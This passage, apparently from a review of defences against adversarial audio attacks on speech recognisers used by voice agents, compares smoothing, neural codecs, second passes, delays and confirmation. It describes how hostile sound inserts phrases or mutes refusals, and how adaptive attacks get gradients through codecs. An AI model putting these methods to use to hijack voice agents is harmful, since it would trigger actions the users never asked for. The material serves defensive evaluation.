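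The vote itself is more practical. A graphics processor can usually handle the 16 copies as one batch. Olivier and Raj call the voting time negligible for 16 copies, though it grows faster than the number of copies and becomes impractical above about 50. The delay for one speaker may then be short, but a server that could otherwise handle 16 speakers could serve only about one.

Smoothing needs no later audio, because a system can add noise to each chunk as it arrives. The vote could still cause a delay, because the 16 copies will not commit a word at the same moment. The system would have to wait for most of them or vote with some missing. Olivier and Raj worked with complete recordings, so they did not face this problem.

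### Passing the sound through a codec

A neural audio codec compresses sound into a short list of codes and rebuilds it, which may discard the fine detail an attack relies on. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, placed three such codecs in front of Whisper and Wav2Vec2. The codec replaces each piece of sound with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then uses a second codebook for what the first one missed, and so on:

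r_{k+1} = r_k − Q_k(r_k)

Q_k picks the nearest entry in codebook k, and r_k is what remains to be encoded. Using more codebooks preserves more of the speech but also more of the attack.

A medium codec setting appeared to work very well against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks that did not account for the codec. The table shows the word error rate (WER) when the perturbation's amplitude is capped at 0.001, on a scale where the loudest sample is 1.

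| Processing before recognition | Whisper | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus, a codec common in internet calls | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Without an attack or a codec, the error rates were 5.3% and 3.9%.

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient through the codec, but picking the nearest entry has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the choice the same. The standard workaround is to run the real codec forwards but compute gradients as if it left the sound unchanged. With this attack and a cap five times as high, Whisper's error rate was only 7.0 to 7.1% with the three neural codecs. The attack did less damage than one that ignored the codec, even though it used a louder sound. Such a result usually means that the attack is broken. It also suggests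 that the codecs add no more than about two points to Whisper's error rate on clean speech.

Prescott and colleagues then built a better attack. While computing the perturbation, they replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted mixture of all of them:

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_l exp(−‖r − e_l‖² / τ)

The entries e_j closest to r get the largest weights, and gradually lowering τ brings the mixture closer to the real choice. The final test always used the unmodified codec. This attack caused substantially more errors with a small or medium number of codebooks, and the apparent advantage of the medium setting largely disappeared. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the attack for each codec, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

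This casts doubt on more favourable results. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) found that EnCodec stopped almost all of its attacks on a language model that takes audio input. Such a result is convincing only if the attacker optimised the sound through the codec using a working gradient.

Codecs process sound in order and could run in front of a streaming recogniser, but Prescott and colleagues did not measure how much delay the codecs add. Their experiments used complete recordings and tested only attacks meant to cause errors.

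### Measures outside the recogniser

Some systems, such as Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, rewrite the transcript after the speaker has finished. This second pass has the complete recording, so it can repair a word that the live pass committed too early, but the repair comes too late if an agent has already acted. Most published attacks, including the sounds that silenced Whisper, succeeded on recognisers that also had the complete recording. A second pass with the same model would probably fail against those attacks again, and it also exposes correct early words to hostile sound late in the utterance. A different model seems the better choice for the second pass, for the same reasons that favour using a second recogniser as a detector, though this is an inference from tests of single recognisers.

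A system can also wait longer when a mistake would be serious, for example before it uses a sum of money or a name. This delays only a few words, so the captions stay fast. The closest evidence on how this works under attack is the matched test by Shao and colleagues, in which a longer look-ahead gave no consistent protection. Extra waiting might still help against short bursts, but that is engineering judgement.

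The delay should depend on the action rather than on a list of risky words, because an attack can remove the words that matter. In the earlier example of the cancelled order, no word on such a list would make the system wait for the missing condition. If the agent waits until the end of the turn before cancelling anything, the condition at least has a chance to arrive.

The agent can state what it is about to do and wait for approval, which relies on the person instead of the recogniser. It should state the action rather than read back the transcript because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a transcript with an inserted phrase can still read naturally. Confirmation adds an exchange of a few seconds, which is reasonable for a payment but tiresome for turning on a light.

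A spoken "yes" is a weak form of confirmation. Li and colleagues' pulse hijacked a ten-command recogniser in nearly every live trial, and telling "yes" from "no" is an even smaller task. Guo and colleagues' muting pulses could also block a spoken refusal. A button on a screen avoids both problems. The case for confirmation also rests on engineering judgement, though there is evidence from attacks that the spoken reply is its weak point.

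The attack results in the table below all come from recognisers that had the complete recording.

| Defence | Later audio needed | Added computation | Cost on clean speech | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-dependency detection | Rest of the recording | One more pass over the first part | False alarms | Failed: every attack evaded it |
| Random number format | None | None | At most 0.02 points for ten of 12 models, up to 0.9 for the others | Failed: one sound worked in all three formats |
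| Comparison of three formats | None | Two more passes | False alarms | Failed: detection no better than chance |
| Three formats plus entropy | None | Two more passes | False alarms | Failed, but only against noise about as loud as the speech |
| Randomised smoothing, 16 copies | None, apart from waiting for the vote | 15 more passes and a vote | WER up from 8% to 11–14% | Partly held: targeted attacks needed 13 to 19 dB more noise |
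| Neural codec | Not measured | Coding and decoding, time not measured | Probably two points or less for Whisper | Apparent advantage largely disappeared |
| Second pass after the utterance | Rest of the utterance | One more pass | Usually improves the text | Engineering judgement; attacks on complete recordings suggest limits |
| Longer delay before costly actions | As long as the operator chooses | Almost none | Slower actions | Engineering judgement; longer look-ahead gave no consistent protection |
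| Confirmation by button | None | Almost none | One more step for the user | Engineering judgement |
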